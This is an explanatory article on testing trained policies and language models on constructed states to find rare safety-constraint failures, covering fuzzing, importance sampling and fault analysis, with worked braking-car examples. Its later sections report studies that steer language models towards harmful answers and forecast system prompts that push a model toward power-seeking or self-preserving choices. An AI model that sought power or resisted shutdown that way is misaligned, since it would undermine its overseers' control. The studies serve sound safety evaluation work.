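# Testing trained policies on constructed states to find where they break safety constraints

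## What does it mean to test a trained policy on constructed states?

Testing on constructed states is a way to check whether an AI system that acts, in the world or in a simulation, meets its safety requirements. The system might be a controller for a car or drone, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that works with files and tools. Engineers usually run such a system in its normal setting and count what goes wrong. In constructed-state testing, the tester instead sets up a particular situation, such as a car 45 metres from a wall, moving at 20 metres per second, then puts the system into it and records what happens. Ordinary operation might produce that situation once in a million runs or never.

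The idea has roots in three fields. Fuzzing, from software engineering, tests programs automatically with large numbers of generated inputs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to 88 standard programs on several versions of UNIX, after stray characters from a noisy phone line had crashed programs thought to be reliable. On each version they tested in full, about a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung. They compared the procedure to a random walk through a program's state space. Falsification, from control engineering, searches for circumstances in which a controller violates its specification. In an early example, *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) used a genetic algorithm to find combinations of simulated malfunctions that provoked noteworthy behaviour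 in an autonomous vehicle's controller. Rare-event simulation, developed in risk analysis and the study of queues, uses statistical methods to estimate very small probabilities. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) applies it to AI-driven machines, which seldom encounter dangerous situations in ordinary simulation. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, now teaches all three approaches together.

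### Agents, states and policies

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. A car's state includes its position, its speed and the road ahead. For a language-model agent, the state is the transcript so far plus its files and tools. An action is one move, such as braking or deleting a file. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A rollout is the sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy step by step from some state.

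Researchers write this down as a Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it from a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution ρ over starting states. A policy π either returns one action for each state, π(s), or a probability for each possible action. The value of a state under π is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

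V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ], starting from s

Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action. Many training methods produce a second network that estimates V or Q, and people often use "the policy's value function" to mean this learned estimate, which can contain errors.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Tests on constructed states rely on this property. If it holds, a car placed at 45 metres and 20 m/s will behave just like a car that drove there. It fails when the description of the state leaves something out, usually memory. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy with a recurrent network carries hidden values from step to step, and that only some of these values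 can arise from a real history. A tester who sets the position and speed but leaves the memory blank may be examining a combination that no run could produce.

### What a safety constraint can require

A safety constraint is a stated condition that the agent's behaviour must satisfy. Wachi and colleagues list seven common mathematical forms of these constraints, and what a test has to measure depends on the form.

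Many constraints specify individual states that the agent must never enter. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Reaching a forbidden state once, in a single run, is enough to show that a policy violates such a rule. Engineers often write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, because ordinary prose can be ambiguous about what counts as a violation.

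Other constraints apply to a whole run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes limits on the sum or mean of some cost, such as the total energy an electric car may use before it reaches a charger. An average speed limit is another example. If the average limit over a 10-kilometre stretch is 100 km/h, a legal trip lasts at least six minutes. A car that covers the first half at 120 km/h takes two and a half minutes, so it has to average about 86 km/h or less over the rest. A single speed reading can't show whether the car has kept the limit, so a tester who starts a simulated car at the halfway mark must also set the elapsed time as part of the state.

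When outcomes depend partly on chance, an absolute ban on unsafe states may be impossible to meet, so designers set a probability threshold instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the agent to stay inside a safe set for the entire run with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps is a different requirement. If one run in a hundred goes wrong and spends 50 steps in forbidden states, the chance of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5 per run. The chance can never exceed the expected number, so limiting the expected number also limits the chance. Wachi and colleagues explain that some researchers take this approach because the expected number is easier to optimise, and accept a stricter rule as a result.

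A failing test also proves less when the constraint sets a threshold than when it forbids failure entirely. One collision refutes "never collide", but to test "collide in at most one run in a million", the tester needs many rollouts and some idea of how often the starting state comes up in service.

### Unsafe states and the unsafe region of a policy

The word "unsafe" can describe a situation or a policy. In a fail state, the violation has already happened, as when a car has hit a wall. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state unsafe if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fail state from there. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed is in an unsafe state whoever drives it. A policy's unsafe region is the set of states from which that policy breaks the constraint. This region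 includes every unsafe state and, if the policy is imperfect, other states too.

Schmalz and Jain define the relation exactly for the worst case over all chance outcomes. Let F(s) be 1 if the policy under test can reach a fail state from s, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 in a fail state, and in any other state it is the largest F among the states that can come next when the policy acts. Let F_min(s) be the smallest value any policy can achieve from s. If F_min(s) = 1, the state is unsafe. If F(s) = 1 but F_min(s) = 0, the policy can fail where another policy would stay safe, so the failure is avoidable. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, give a driving example in which another object may crash into the car whatever the policy does, or the policy may accelerate towards a wall. They count only the second as a bug, and they call the single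 decision that turns a safe state into an unsafe one a fault.

Papers use the term "unsafe region" differently. Schmalz and Jain use it for the set of states from which no policy can avoid failure, while Marzari and colleagues use it for the states in which the policy under test picks an unsafe action, which is closer to the sense above.

The worst case can also be too strict a test. With enough bad luck, almost any drive ends in a crash, so F is 1 nearly everywhere. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses the probability that the agent fails from a given starting condition. The unsafe region is then the set of states where this probability is above the constraint's limit.

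### The parts of a probe

A probe is one test. It needs a way to make the state, a way to query the policy, and a test oracle, which is the rule, program, model or person that determines whether the outcome was a violation.

The most direct way to make a state is to write it into a simulator. The simulator must accept any state the tester specifies, and some of the search algorithms that Corso and colleagues survey also require it to advance a single time step from that state. Many companies have suitable simulators. *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, describes makers of autonomous systems that have very advanced simulators containing their own control software. Other testers have less control over the state. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the tester chooses only the initial condition, such as the shape of a race track or the joint positions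 of a simulated humanoid. Everything else is random, and the tester can neither see nor control it.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) tested agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. To reach a chosen point in a level, they replayed a stored sequence of actions from the start, then handed control to the agent. This required no exact information about the state. A test was invalid if the replay kept ending the game before the handover. Because both the game and the agent can behave randomly, they ran each test ten times and reported how often it failed.

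The least demanding test checks a single action. The tester gives the network a state and reads its output, without running a simulator. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise analysis. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and "forward" must never get the highest score, even when sensor noise shifts the inputs a little. But a series of actions that each look acceptable can still lead to a crash, so the alternative is to run the policy from the constructed state and watch what happens. This requires a working environment and a decision about when to stop. Tappler and colleagues run the agent for 40 steps and advise a length well beyond the shortest path to a failure.

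Neither query requires examining the network's internals. Corso and colleagues call this black-box testing and contrast it with white-box methods such as formal verification. White-box methods use a mathematical model of the system to prove that no failure exists or to find one, but they are hard to apply to large systems.

Judging the outcome of a test can be trivial or take most of the effort. Miller and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, which a short script can check. *SaFUZZ*, the drone-testing pipeline in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), uses a decision tree to sort tests into passing, failing and invalid. A test is invalid if it did not run as planned, for example because a delay triggered it in the wrong context. Building the tree took a lot of time and expert knowledge of drones. *EAST* (2026), a framework for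 testing robots and other physical agents in simulated replicas, also checks that the policy encountered the hazard, and it separates safety violations from ordinary failures to finish the job. A delivery robot therefore fails the safety test if it clips a child, even if it then delivers the parcel, but passes if it stops in front of the child and gives up.

The oracle's job is even harder when it must determine whether another policy would have done better. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, by Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, calls oracle design a major challenge in planning problems, where a bug is a state from which the policy's plan is worse than the best plan.

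### A braking car

A car on a straight road is approaching a stationary obstacle. It can hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s², but it cannot steer. The state consists of the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 5), or v²/10, metres to stop. The safety constraint is that it must never reach the obstacle while still moving.

The trained policy holds speed until the obstacle is 30 metres away and then brakes fully. Training covered speeds up to 15 m/s. At that speed the car stops in 22.5 metres, so ordinary runs in this range never end in a collision, however many there are. But the policy starts braking at 30 metres regardless of speed. Above about 17.3 m/s, the stopping distance, v²/10, exceeds 30 metres, and the car hits the obstacle no matter how far away it starts.

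The tester now constructs two states in which the car is travelling at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. In the first, the obstacle is 45 metres away, so braking at once would stop the car 5 metres short. The policy holds speed for 15 metres and brakes over the remaining 30, and since 20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. In the second, the obstacle is 35 metres away. The car again hits it at 10 m/s, but even immediate braking would have ended in a collision at about 7 m/s. Because this crash was unavoidable, it would be a mistake to count it as a defect of the policy.

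The same reasoning divides the whole distance-speed plane:

| Part of the plane | Condition | Example | Result under the policy | Result of braking at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stays safe | d ≥ v²/10 and v ≤ 17.3 | 45 m, 15 m/s | stops 7.5 m short | stops 22.5 m short |
| Avoidable failure | d ≥ v²/10 and v > 17.3 | 45 m, 20 m/s | hits at 10 m/s | stops 5 m short |
| Unsafe state | d < v²/10 | 35 m, 20 m/s | hits at 10 m/s | hits at about 7 m/s |

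The policy's unsafe region consists of the avoidable failures and the unsafe states. On a rectangle from 0 to 100 metres and 0 to 30 m/s, the policy is safe in about 52% of the area, fails avoidably in 18%, and cannot avoid failure in 30%. A tester who picked points in the rectangle at random would need five or six probes, on average, to find an avoidable failure. The 18% is a share of the area, not an accident rate, because it doesn't account for how often real cars are in those states. The boundaries also depend on which actions the tester allows. For example, the state at 35 metres might be safe if the car could swerve.

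Whether a test finds the fault depends on the query, even in a problem this small. At 45 metres and 20 m/s the policy's next action is "hold", which is harmless in itself because braking would still work for another 5 metres, or a quarter of a second. A rollout shows that the policy brakes too late, but only if the rollout is long enough to include the collision at 2.75 seconds, so a two-second rollout would pass. A one-action query can also expose the problem if the tester picks a state closer to the 40-metre braking limit. At 41 metres, with one decision every tenth of a second, "hold" takes the car to 39 metres, and from there no policy can stop it in time.

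### What a trained policy contributes to its own audit

In the car example, a formula gives the boundary of the unsafe region. Nobody has such a formula for a network with hundreds of inputs, so the tester has to find out where to look. The trained policy's actions, value estimates and earlier training versions can help.

The policy's actions are the easiest to get, since the tester can collect them for thousands of constructed states without running the environment. Querying the car's policy over a grid of distances and speeds would show that it starts braking at 30 metres whether the car is moving at 5 m/s or 25 m/s. Because a faster car needs more distance to stop, an engineer could suspect a problem from this result without seeing a crash.

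Value estimates carry information about danger because of how designers usually set rewards. In the typical case that Jain and colleagues describe, the agent gets a positive reward for reaching the goal and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. A low estimate can therefore mean that training has linked similar states with the penalty, but it can also mean that the goal is far away. And the car never went faster than 15 m/s in training, so its value estimate at 20 m/s is an extrapolation and may be much too high.

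Earlier versions help because, as Uesato and colleagues observe, agents from earlier in training typically fail more often than the finished agent but in related ways. Suppose an earlier version of the car's policy began to brake 20 metres from the obstacle. It would hit the obstacle at any speed above about 14.1 m/s, which lies inside the training range. The training records would therefore contain collisions, all near the top speed, which is a good reason to probe the finished policy at high speed. Uesato and colleagues use such records to train a failure predictor, a model that estimates the probability of failure from each starting state. They concede that this approach is insufficient if the finished policy's failures are nothing like those of its predecessors.

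## Why can ordinary test runs miss rare failures?

If a policy fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The true rate could be just under that figure or a thousand times smaller. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to doctors and surgeons for judging reports of zero complications.

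One simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 runs. It would complete 10,000 runs without a fall about 91% of the time. A humanoid ten times worse would do so about 40% of the time, so 10,000 runs without a fall is only weak evidence that a tester has the better one. To have a 95% chance of seeing the better one fall at least once, the tester needs about 330,000 runs, which is more than its entire training took. Measuring its failure rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 falls, or 11 million runs.

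The rule also assumes that test runs resemble runs in service. If a tester never samples wet roads, even many clean runs provide no evidence of how the policy handles wet roads. As a policy improves, a fixed number of randomly chosen runs also turns up fewer of the failures that remain. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*.

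The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no case of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. Much smaller rates also matter when a model is widely used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries will give about one a day if it receives a million queries a day.

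Angell's team also measured how often a single answer per request misses harmful behavior. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When the models answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of one), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

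### How weaker agents show where to look

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried to find rare failures with far fewer runs. They tested a driving agent and a humanoid agent. For the driving agent, in the TORCS simulator, the starting state was the shape of the race track, described by 12 numbers, and the agent failed if it hit a wall. The humanoid had to stay standing from a given pose, and it failed if its head dropped below 70 centimetres. The team took these poses from successful runs of a different trained agent, so another policy had managed to stay standing from each one.

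Their main tool is the failure predictor, written f(x) for a starting state x. It learns from the training records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often than the finished one. Running the finished humanoid 300,000 times would produce only about three falls, too few for the predictor to learn what dangerous poses have in common. Each record gave the starting state, the outcome, the point in training, and (where it applied) how much random noise the training process had added to the agent's actions. The team left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very frequently, and trained the predictors on the last 150,000 driving runs and the last 200,000 humanoid runs.

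A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x)·h(θ), where g depends only on the starting state x and h only on the version θ of the agent. A version that fails 1,000 times as often as the final one then gives 1,000 times as many failures to learn g from. The final agent's h is still hard to learn because that agent rarely fails, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the ranking of states doesn't change.

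The tester draws a large batch of states from the ordinary distribution (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses), runs the agent only from the state that the learned predictor f rates worst, and repeats with a fresh batch until the agent fails. Rating a state takes very little computation compared with simulating a run. The tester uses fresh batches because f contains errors, and its highest value may be one of them. If f were exact, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single worst state.

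The team tried this on five agents per task. For the median driving agent, random testing needed about 1,000 runs to find a crash and the guided search needed 5. For the median humanoid, random testing needed 110,000 runs and the guided search needed 33. The median speed-ups were 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. The guided search for the humanoid took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

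Another, simpler method reran the finished agent from the states where it had failed during training. This took about 10,000 runs to find a failure for the median humanoid. For one humanoid, none of the old failures recurred, although the agent still failed elsewhere. For the driving agents, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that the test distribution could produce, and none recurred. An agent can learn to handle the states where it once failed and still fail in similar ones, so a predictor that generalises from the training records works better than the records alone.

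### From failures to a failure rate

A search that favours dangerous states finds failures much more often than they occur in service, so its failure count greatly overstates the risk. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let ρ(x) be the probability of starting state x in ordinary operation, and q(x) the probability with which the tester picks it. Each failure then counts as w(x) = ρ(x)/q(x) failures, and the estimate is the average over all n test runs:

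estimated failure rate = (1/n) · [ w(x₁)c₁ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ ], where c is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success

Suppose that 1 start in 1,000 is hard, and that the agent fails from hard starts half the time and never from the others. The true failure rate is 0.0005, so random testing finds one failure per 2,000 runs on average. A tester who knows which starts are hard can use them for half the runs, giving each a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for choosing them more often. In 1,000 runs, about 500 begin from hard starts and 250 of those fail. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, which is the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 5%, and random testing would need roughly 670,000 runs to match that.

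Uesato and colleagues prove that the error is smallest when the tester picks each start x with probability q(x) proportional to ρ(x)·√f(x), where ρ(x) is the start's probability under the ordinary distribution and f(x) is the probability that it leads to failure. The square root appears because the outcome from a given start is partly chance. For example, suppose two starts are equally common, but one always leads to failure and the other does so 1% of the time. The second contributes a hundredth as many failures, but its outcomes are much less certain, so it gets a tenth as many runs instead of a hundredth. In practice, the tester draws a start from the ordinary distribution and keeps it with probability √f(x).

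The estimate is correct on average for any q, as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being picked. Suppose the example has a second hard group, also 1 start in 1,000, from which the agent also fails half the time. The true rate is now 0.001. If the predictor gives this group a risk of zero, the tester never picks it, and the estimate stays at 0.0005. The tester can't detect this from the data, because the first group still produces 250 failures and the estimate's typical error still appears to be 5%.

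A predicted risk slightly above zero restores the guarantee in theory, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off. If the tester picks the second group once in 100,000 runs, each failure there has a weight of 100. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain no such failures and give an estimate of 0.0005. About one test in 200 will contain one, which raises the estimate to about 0.1, a hundred times the true rate.

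A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of starts from the ordinary distribution, regardless of the predictor's ratings. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) both do this when applying importance sampling, the first to language-model benchmarks and the second to controllers. With a share of one tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so a single failure can no longer dominate the result. But the tester still samples the missed group only once in 10,000 runs, a tenth as often as with random testing.

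Uesato's team checked for missed groups by first measuring each agent's true failure rate with millions of ordinary runs, 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then measured how many runs each method needed to estimate that rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. For driving, guided testing needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, guided testing needed 15,000 and random testing needed 510,000. These gains of about 14 and 34 times are much smaller than the gains in search, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

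The team also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so those results could not be used to choose among them. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. The last version was not the safest, because reliability sometimes fell during training.

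### Do strong agents fail where weak ones did?

All of this depends on the final agent failing in ways related to its predecessors' failures, and it might not. Late in training, a humanoid might learn a quick recovery step that keeps it from falling in most poses but trips it in one that earlier versions handled easily. The records from those versions would then wrongly mark that pose as safe.

Uesato and colleagues reply that random testing often has little chance of finding any failure on a practical budget, so even an imperfect guide is a large improvement. This is a good reason to use the method to find failures, but a weaker reason to trust a low estimate. They also note that a predictor trained on weak agents usually overestimates risk. That doesn't help if it overestimates all states evenly, because what matters is how a state ranks against the others. Finally, their humanoid predictor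 compares each new pose with the most similar ones in the records and gives a higher risk when nothing similar exists. This helps with unfamiliar poses, but not in the example above, where the records are plentiful but misleading.

Another suggestion is to run random and guided tests side by side and use the random result if it contains several failures. This never takes more than twice as much effort as random testing alone, but if the random runs find no failures, the tester must still rely on the predictor.

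The best evidence for the assumption is the comparison with millions of ordinary runs, since a large group of missed failures would have made the estimate too low. The comparison covers two simulated tasks, and in each the weaker agents came from the same training process as the final one. Testers who can't do millions of runs need the method most, but they can't repeat this check.

Later work is mixed on how well one agent's failures help predict another's. *ReAP* (2026) trains a monitor on one robot policy's runs and uses it to predict the failures of a different policy. The monitor is less accurate than one trained on the second policy's own runs, but fairly close. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests whether predictors can identify, early in a run, which of an agent's attempts at the same task will fail. Across 17 models, the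 early signal of failure is weaker for more capable models (a correlation of −0.66). These predictors use the beginning of a run instead of rating a constructed state, but the result suggests that signs of failure learned from weak agents may not work as well on strong ones.

A related shortcut is to look for failures in a fast, crude simulator and then try to reproduce them in an accurate one. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) found failures this way with far fewer steps in the accurate simulator. But according to the paper, this bias toward the crude simulator's failures could badly underestimate the total probability of failure, because it draws the search away from failures that only the accurate simulator can produce.

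### Making a language model fail more often

A language model can fail rarely even on a fixed prompt, because it picks each token at random according to its probability. Angell and colleagues estimate how often this happens by sampling from a less safe version of the model, which they make by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so they can calculate it under both versions and weight each answer by the original probability divided by the altered one. If the original model would give a particular harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸ and the altered one with probability 10⁻⁵, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

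The mathematics is the same as for the humanoid, but the weaker version is used differently. Uesato's team used weaker agents to choose the starts and then ran the final agent, so every failure they counted was one the final agent produced. Here the altered model writes the answers, and it has to write the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. Angell and colleagues report matching the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest failures. They also found that an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to its paraphrases. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45% when another model reworded the request.

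*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term "under-coverage" for an altered model that neglects some of the original's failures. Reichherzer and colleagues show how much damage this can do. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code, which made insecure answers rare. To make them common again, they reversed the change that fine-tuning had made to the token probabilities and continued in the same direction, past the original model:

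log p_α = log p_base + α·(log p_base − log p_tuned) + a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1

An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and larger values give models that fail increasingly often. The researchers estimated the fine-tuned model's failure rate in two ways from a single batch of 1,024 answers at a high α. One method used importance sampling. The other measured how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changed with α and extended that trend linearly back to −1. Pernice and Aranguri had earlier fitted a similar line through measurements at several settings in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

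The table shows some of the results for writing whole functions. Each estimate is divided by the rate from direct counting, so a perfect estimate would be 1. The task numbers come from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The third column gives the share of the fine-tuned model's failing programs that also appeared in the altered model's batch.

| Task | Directly counted rate | Failures reproduced | Importance sampling | Straight-line estimate |
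|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-329 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| CWE-502, step 8 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| CWE-502, step 9 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| CWE-326 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 94% | 0.80 | 1.86 |

In the first row, importance sampling put the failure rate almost 80 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02. This is the vanishing group from the example above, but in a real model. In the second row, one rare failure with a huge weight made the estimate 11 times too high. The tester could have seen the problem from the third column, but filling it in requires the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

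The straight-line estimate did better where the altered model missed failures, though it was still eight times too low in the third row. Of the 41 failure rates that Reichherzer and colleagues tested, 37 had straight-line estimates within a factor of three of the direct count. The straight-line method relies on a different assumption, that the trend stays straight all the way back. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

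*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of an altered one and, while the answers are still incomplete, shifts the remaining budget towards the more informative ones. All of these methods need to produce some failures, which may be impossible when the rare event is a triggering input instead of an unlucky answer. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest behaviours and so returns an estimate of zero. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly, and calls for ways to estimate the risk without finding a failing input.

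### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

One such approach extrapolates from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. This can be 0.1% for a query that has never visibly caused trouble. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores the share S(ψ) of queries above a given score often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

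log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. From the first threshold to the second, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Extending the line means assuming that −log p falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for p is then about 5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

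Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests some misses were very large, though mostly on tiny probabilities. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

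They also generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and forecast how likely the worst of them would be to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had raised the probability above one half.

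All of these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that even then, the forecast can be far too low. If one kind of input is too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other inputs. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

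Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster can fix this if a model's behaviour on common inputs is little help in predicting its behaviour on rare ones, so they change the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. The training may lower a risk score but not raise one, which discourages the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous. For an agent that had to cross a grid containing rare traps, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and also improved the agent's performance. In a game where a language model had to protect a password, the factor was about 60. The pool still has to contain the rare kinds of input, because the training can't correct forecasts for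 kinds that were left out.

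## When is a failure the policy's fault?

A search for dangerous states finds many crashes, and some of them are not the policy's fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) searched for likely collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian at a crossing by controlling the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. The car was not to blame for most of the collisions found. In one, the car slowed down as it should and the pedestrian walked into its side. When the team added a second car and a second pedestrian, the search kept finding cases where the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

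Before blaming the policy, a tester has to rule out that no policy could have avoided the failure from the constructed state, that the state was physically impossible, and that it could never come up in use. These need different checks, and each check can be wrong.

### Tracing a crash back to a decision

Jain and colleagues deal with hopeless states in three steps. First, a fuzzing algorithm searches for a run of the policy that ends in a fail state. Where chance allows several outcomes, it favours the one that seems closest to a violation. Then, for each state along that run, a test oracle determines whether another policy could have stayed safe from there. If so, the failure from that state was avoidable, and the state counts as a bug. Finally, fault analysis finds the decision that took the agent from a safe state to an unsafe one.

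Testers need fault analysis because one mistake can produce a long series of bugs. If a car accelerates into a wall, the earlier states of the run also count as bugs, including the corner it turned 27 steps before, even though its decision there may have been good.

For example, suppose the braking car, which does not brake until it is 30 metres from the obstacle, starts 50 metres away at 20 m/s. It needs 40 metres to stop and makes a decision every tenth of a second, or every 2 metres while it holds speed.

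| Distance to obstacle | Speed | Policy's action | Could any policy still avoid the collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 20 m/s | hold | yes, with 2 m to spare |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | hold | yes, but only by braking now |
| 38 m | 20 m/s | hold | no |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | brake | no |
| 0 m | 10 m/s | none | collision |

The tester works backwards from the collision and finds only hopeless states until reaching the one at 40 metres. The policy's fault is therefore its decision to hold speed there, 2.5 seconds before the crash. Its earlier decisions to hold speed were harmless, and braking at 30 metres was right but too late.

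Changing the decision at fault may not be enough to fix the policy. If the car braked at 40 metres and then returned to its usual policy, it would hold speed again a tenth of a second later and still crash. Slowing it enough takes six changed decisions. Jain and colleagues measure this by checking whether a state has a safe policy that differs from the tested one at most r times in any run. When r = 1 is enough, changing a single decision per run prevents the failure.

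A run that begins in a safe state and ends in a fail state must contain at least one fault, because somewhere the agent crosses from safe to unsafe. It can contain several, because after the first fault the agent may get lucky, return to a safe state and make another mistake. Jain and colleagues tested neural-network policies on planning puzzles, transport problems and simple control tasks such as balancing a pole. Their main algorithm found a fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always just one. In the remaining unsafe runs, either the run began in an unsafe state or the algorithm could not finish the analysis.

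Because these definitions assume the worst luck, a very unpredictable environment has few safe states and so hardly any faults. A tester could instead measure how much a decision raised the lowest achievable probability of failure, say from 1% to 6%. A model checker, a program that analyses a complete model of the environment, can calculate such values exactly. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker's values for states and actions as the correct answers when testing whether language models explain a policy's decisions correctly.

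### Deciding whether a safe policy exists

A state is safe if at least one action leads only to safe states, whatever chance does. In the notation of the first section, where F_min is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one:

F_min(s) = 1 if s is a fail state; otherwise the minimum over actions a of the maximum of F_min(s′) over the possible next states s′

An algorithm can prove that a state is safe by finding one policy that works, but it has to rule out every possible policy to prove that the state is unsafe.

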